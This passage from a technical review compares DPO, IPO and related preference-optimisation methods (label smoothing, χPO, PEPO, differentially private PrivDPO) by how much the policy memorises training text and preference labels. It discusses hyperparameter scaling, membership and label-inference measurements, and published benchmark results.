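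Targets of 100 to 500 are also far too high to prevent memorisation. In the earlier example of a 64-token response, a margin of 50 was enough for greedy decoding to reproduce the entire text. A developer who tunes IPO for answer quality may therefore choose a target that barely limits what the policy can memorise. One epoch may be too short to reach such margins, but then the protection comes from the short training run rather than from IPO's target.

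Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, reports results that seem to favour DPO strongly over IPO. Rho's method, MADPO, uses a separate reward model to strengthen the training signal on difficult pairs and weaken it on easy ones. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR with each method, and another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO, depending on the sampling temperature, but by 31 to 35 points against DPO.

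Rho concludes that IPO's uniform target is too rigid for summarisation, but unequal tuning could also explain much of the gap. Rho tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method. These include the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO on the same dataset, 0.05, but not the best for IPO, 0.005. IPO's target in Rho's experiment therefore could not exceed 50, half the target that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and Rho trained only small added matrices (LoRA), so the best values may not carry over. Rho also did not compare DPO and IPO directly, and the win rate between them can't be worked out from their results against a third method.

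If IPO performs poorly because of its tight target, then the settings that restrain the policy most also make its answers worse. IPO would still be useful to a developer who puts privacy first, but the protection would reduce answer quality in a way that comparisons of the best-tuned models don't show.

### Why short runs cannot settle the question

Published values of τ are even harder to compare because some code averages log-probabilities over tokens and some sums them. For two 100-token responses, τ = 0.1 with averages sets the same target as τ = 0.001 with sums. Gorbatovski and colleagues list IPO among the methods that use sums, but if a study reports only τ, the target it used could differ by a factor of 100 for responses of this length.

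Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update's gradient, may further reduce the difference between IPO and DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues capped the norm at 2. At the start of training, the formulas multiply the shared gradient bracket by 1,000 for IPO with τ = 0.001 and by 0.0015 for DPO with β = 0.003. Unless the code rescales the IPO loss, the cap would shrink IPO's gradients at almost every step but rarely shrink DPO's. IPO's gradient would then stay at the cap for most of the way to the target margin, instead of shrinking steadily as the margin grows.

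The most important limitation is probably that the runs were short. The puzzle experiment ran for two epochs and the other four studies ran for one. Because DPO's margin grows more and more slowly, most published comparisons may end before the two losses behave very differently.

None of the five studies compares how much training text DPO and IPO models reproduce. Pappu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues each tested only one of the two losses. Researchers could run a matched experiment by choosing β and τ so that both policies rank held-out pairs equally well after one epoch, and then keep training for ten or more. After each epoch, they could measure ranking accuracy on training and held-out pairs, and the share of chosen responses that each policy has memorised.

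## Other ways to limit what is kept of the pairs

IPO's fixed target limits the margin on each pair. Developers can also limit what a policy keeps of the pairs by training more gently, changing the loss in other ways, letting the policy write its own responses, or changing what the pairs contain. Researchers designed most of these methods to improve answers or to cope with wrong labels. Where nobody has measured a method's effect on memorisation, we have to infer it from how the method trains the policy.

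### A larger β and a single pass

With a larger β, DPO's push on a pair fades at a smaller margin. At a margin of 10, the push is still 54% of its initial strength when β = 0.1, but only 1.3% when β = 0.5. This should reduce overfitting and label memorisation. It has less effect on verbatim memorisation, because β acts on the margin, not the probability of either response.

Raising β to protect labels can reduce answer quality. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO for quality, the best values of β were between 0.003 and 0.05. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when the data is uncertain, so raising β may reduce that stability.

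Training for fewer epochs limits every kind of memorisation that depends on repetition. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical short run in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 64 pairs, 150 warm-up steps and a single pass through the data. On Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 dialogue pairs, that is about 2,500 updates. The average margin on unseen pairs ended between 3 and 5 for three models of about 3 billion parameters, which is no higher than the target IPO would set with τ = 0.1.

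Longer runs can also produce worse answers. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with DPO for multiple epochs. The win rate against the starting model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on evaluation pairs did not give the best answers. A developer who wants to limit overfitting can still reasonably use that loss to decide when to stop, since it measures the fit to unseen pairs, but the answers may be somewhat worse than those from another checkpoint.

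### Smoothed labels and noise-robust losses

Label smoothing trains the policy as if each label had a small probability s of being wrong. The loss on a pair becomes −(1 − s) log σ(βh) − s log σ(−βh), and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(1-s)\,\sigma(-\beta h)=s\,\sigma(\beta h)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

Smoothing gives a pair with a single label a finite best margin, however often the policy trains on it. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.1, that margin is 22. Reducing it to 5 without changing β would require s = 0.38, which treats the labels as barely better than guesses. Smoothing therefore limits how strongly a policy can fit a memorised label, but only loosely at moderate settings.

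Noise-robust DPO has the opposite effect on a single label. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss so that its average over random label flips equals the DPO loss on the true label:

$$\frac{-(1-s)\log\sigma(\beta h)+s\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2s}$$

Because of the plus sign before the second term, this loss has no finite best margin and keeps falling without limit as h grows. With s = 0.1, the size of its gradient with respect to h never drops below a fifth of its initial value, whereas DPO's gradient approaches zero as h grows. In theory, a long training run with this loss would fit individual labels more closely than DPO does.

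The corrected loss can still give better answers. In *Provably Robust DPO*, it had significantly higher win rates than DPO and label smoothing, including when GPT-4 judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and tested the policies on clean data. DPO was highly sensitive to the reversed labels. Label smoothing and the corrected loss slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates.

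Two other methods did better in that test. Dr. DPO, proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, changes how much each pair counts in training. *CompassDPO* weakens the parts of an update that conflict with the current margins and stops a few extreme pairs from dominating a batch. It performed best at every rate. Both methods could make a policy less likely to memorise exceptional labels, but such a label may record a real minority preference rather than a mistake. Performance on clean data doesn't measure how many wrong labels a policy has memorised. Measuring that would require checking how the policy ranks the reversed training pairs.

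### A fine-tuning term on the chosen responses

Because DPO can make chosen responses less likely, some developers add a fine-tuning term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The added term raises the chosen response's probability whatever happens to the rejected one, and continues to do so after the policy has learned the ranking. With β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes on the chosen response's log-probability with strength 0.05, so a term with λ = 0.01 is a fifth as strong. At a margin of 50, DPO's push has dropped to about 0.0007, and the added term is about 15 times as strong.

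The same term will probably make the policy reproduce more of the text, though this is an inference from the loss, not a measured result. The risk is greatest for an opening that both responses share, because DPO alone does not train the policy to produce it.

The risk depends on whose text the term uses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) writes the term as an average over the reference model's own responses. That version would mostly reinforce what the model already produces, whereas fine-tuning on answers written by people would train the policy on those exact words. Huang and colleagues also prove that the term does not generally prevent overoptimisation. The existing guarantees require the set of possible policies to be convex, which is not true of language models.

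### Fresh responses from the policy

A policy that never trains on the recorded responses has little opportunity to memorise their text. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They first trained a preference model on about 93,000 pairs of summaries to predict which of two responses people would prefer. For each prompt, the policy then generated two new summaries, and the preference model estimated the probability p that the first was better. The policy trained on both possible labels, weighted by p and 1 − p.

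The IPO loss is the same as before, but the margin that minimises it for each pair now depends on how clear the preference is. As in RLHF, the recorded responses affect the policy only through a score, so verbatim memorisation should be similarly rare, though the policy can still pick up general biases. In this experiment, the policy's prompts came from a separate collection of news articles, so this stage did not use the preference dataset's prompts either.

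Sampling made training take more compute. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 processors for the online runs and 8 for the offline ones, along with a 3-billion-parameter preference model for a policy of 770 million parameters. With a language model as judge, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 61% of the time and ordinary RLHF's 79% of the time. The comparison with RLHF is less reliable, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well those checkpoints performed against one fixed RLHF checkpoint.

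They also varied the regularisation strength, using the same values for IPO and DPO. The two performed similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster at larger ones. Scale may again explain part of the difference, since the same value initially restrains IPO four times as much as DPO. Stronger regularisation also meant IPO needed more training to reach its best performance, which could offset some of the protection if developers train for longer to compensate.

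### Methods aimed at overoptimisation

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overoptimising by moving towards responses that the data covers poorly. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference model would give one time in 1,000. The KL penalty is proportional to the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9, whereas their measure of how poorly the data covers this policy is 1,000.

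χPO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio ρ itself. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing each log ρ in the loss with ρ + log ρ.

This change might also limit verbatim memorisation. Suppose training makes the chosen landlord answer 100 times more likely and leaves the probability of the rejected one unchanged. With β = 0.1, DPO's push on the chosen answer is still 77% of its initial strength, but χPO's has fallen to 0.3%. A hundredfold increase adds only 4.6 to the log-probability, or an average of 0.07 per token for a 64-token response, which would rarely change the most likely token. A short or highly predictable response could still become easy to extract. A single label still has no finite best margin under χPO, because the policy can always widen the gap by making the rejected response less likely. Huang and colleagues designed χPO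 for answer quality, and their theory assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the pairs.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, does not need this assumption. It splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains a small set of added weights on each to produce several policies. To answer a prompt, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, apart from a prompt-specific correction, and rescales the results to sum to one. The combined policy therefore gives a response only if all the policies assign it a reasonably high probability.

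PEPO could block the recitation of rare text. Suppose one of three policies trained on the landlord pair and raised the chosen answer's probability from e⁻⁴⁰ to e⁻⁶, while the other two left it at e⁻⁴⁰. The combined policy uses the lowest of the three probabilities before rescaling, so it will not recite the answer. This rule does not hide decreases. If the same policy lowered the rejected answer's probability from e⁻³⁰ to e⁻⁸⁶, the combined policy would use e⁻⁸⁶, and a membership inference attack could detect the drop. Duplicates would also weaken the protection, because the theory behind PEPO spreads repeated examples evenly over the subsets, and every policy could then memorise them. A developer concerned with privacy would keep all copies in one subset.

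In tests with UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off over several epochs instead of falling. At each method's best epoch, the win rates against the starting model for a Llama model were 76.1% with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus a fine-tuning term. For Mistral 7B, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. χPO's guarantee did not apply in these tests because models other than the starting model had written UltraFeedback's responses.

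PEPO's guarantee hardly applies to these tests. It covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and even with 1,000 prompts and 10 responses it would need 51 policies for 95% confidence, while the tests used two or three. Adding more policies made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy had less data. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate an answer, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further.

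### A guarantee for the labels

Unlike the methods so far, differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn in the worst case. It adds randomness to training so that changing one record has only a small effect on the probability of any outcome. The standard version protects the prompt, both responses and the label. Jiang and colleagues applied it to DPO with a loose privacy budget of ε = 16, and the policy ranked 55% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 64% without differential privacy. Training also took six times as long.

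PrivDPO protects only the label and assumes that the attacker already knows the text. If reversing one label changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, the attacker's odds of guessing that label can improve by no more than the same factor. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 62% confidence with ε = 0.5 and 73% with ε = 1. The values of ε add up over epochs, so three passes at ε = 1 each would allow 95%, and training for fewer epochs gives a stronger guarantee.

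PrivDPO relies on the fact that the label affects only one number in a pair's gradient. The DPO gradient is −βψv, where v is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities and ψ is the weight σ(−βh). Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v alone. PrivDPO therefore replaces ψ with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex]\psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\end{cases}$$

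Suppose the policy is undecided about the landlord pair, so ψ = 0.5, and ε = 1. The policy then gets a push of 1.08, towards the chosen answer with a probability of 73% or towards the rejected one with a probability of 27%. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the two probabilities would be swapped. The average push towards the preferred answer is still 0.5, and much of the noise cancels within a batch.

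A simpler method, randomised response, reverses each label with 27% probability at ε = 1 and then runs ordinary DPO. Its average gradient equals that of label smoothing with s = 0.27, but smoothing does not provide the same privacy guarantee because it always gives the true label the larger weight. The table gives ranking accuracy on unseen pairs from Anthropic's dataset, mostly from single runs, with results that vary by about one percentage point between runs.

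| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| DPO without privacy | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

PrivDPO was 1.2 to 2.7 points less accurate than DPO at ε = 1, and about 5 points less accurate at ε = 0.5. GPT-4.1 chose the answers from PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 over those from DPO 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the model being trained. At the same ε, accuracy was higher for larger Qwen models, at 63.2% with 7 billion parameters and 65.2% with 32 billion. PrivDPO added almost nothing to the training time.

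### What MemAdv measures

Jiang and colleagues tested for label memorisation directly by having an attacker guess which response the labeller preferred, based on how much training had raised each response's probability. Their measure, MemAdv, is the attacker's gain in accuracy over an untrained model on the training pairs, minus the same gain on test pairs. If accuracy rises from 52% to 76% on training pairs and from 52% to 66% on test pairs, MemAdv is 10 percentage points. When the untrained model does equally well on both sets, MemAdv equals the gap in ranking accuracy between training and test pairs, so it measures overfitting and average label memorisation together.

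| Method | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without privacy | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The DPO figures probably overstate what DPO itself memorised. In the main comparison, the ordinary DPO model was first fine-tuned on only the chosen responses, which reveals the labels, while the private models were fine-tuned equally on both responses. The attack measures changes from the model before fine-tuning, so it would pick up the effects of both fine-tuning and DPO.

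The randomised-response results allow an estimate of DPO's share. If 27% of the labels are reversed and the policy memorises them all equally well, its advantage on the true labels should be 46% of what it would be without reversals. The measured advantages of 0.7 to 1.2 points would then correspond to about 1.5 to 2.6 points without reversals, far below the 7 to 10 reported for ordinary DPO. This estimate is rough because random labels may be harder or easier to memorise than real ones. Running ordinary DPO after fine-tuning on both responses would settle the question.

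Fine-tuning on both responses hides the label but exposes the policy to more text, so verbatim memorisation could increase. PrivDPO protects only the labels, not the prompts or responses. It protects each label separately, so the policy could still reveal a general taste or opinion of someone who labelled hundreds of pairs. Jiang and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. They also note that their analysis does not directly extend to IPO, but a similar method may be possible because reversing a label changes the coefficient of v in IPO's gradient by 2/τ at every margin.

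### Pairs that penalise disclosure

Developers can also use preference pairs to discourage disclosure. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* added pairs concerning 100 invented private identifiers to ordinary DPO training. In these pairs, the rejected response revealed an identifier and the chosen one did not. The privacy test measured the average log-probability per token that a model assigned to the rest of each identifier when given its start.

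Adding 1,076 of these pairs to 1,000 ordinary ones lowered the average from −8.0 to −10.6 for a 270-million-parameter Gemma model and from −7.3 to −31.9 for a 2-billion-parameter one. But the model without privacy pairs had not been trained on the identifiers, so there was no memorisation to remove. The test also used the same identifiers that appeared in the rejected responses, so it shows that DPO can suppress particular strings but not whether a model would protect other people's data.

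Suppressing the identifiers can itself expose them. A random guess from the larger model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a log-probability of −12.5, so a value of −31.9 makes the identifiers far less likely than random text. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities could use this to recognise them. The privacy pairs also did not reliably hide the helpfulness pairs. With 269 privacy pairs, the AUC for detecting helpfulness pairs fell from 0.82 to 0.66, but with 1,076 the improvement disappeared. These tests used as few as 17 training pairs per group.

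Accuracy on helpfulness pairs hardly changed. On harmlessness pairs, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 46.1% to 42.7%, while the larger model's showed no steady trend.

DPO can teach a policy to recite chosen responses, but it can also reduce recitation of text a model has already memorised. In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Punishing Memory, Rewarding Amnesia*, Jeong (2025) applied DPO with memorised outputs as the rejected responses and non-memorised outputs as the chosen ones. This reduced a fine-tuned model's memorisation rate by an average of 88% across sampling temperatures, with no significant loss of performance.

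This approach works only on text that the developer knows the model has memorised, and it requires training on that text again. A lower rate of reproduction also does not prove that the model has lost the text. Further training on harmless facts, as in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, could show whether the text is gone or only harder to extract.
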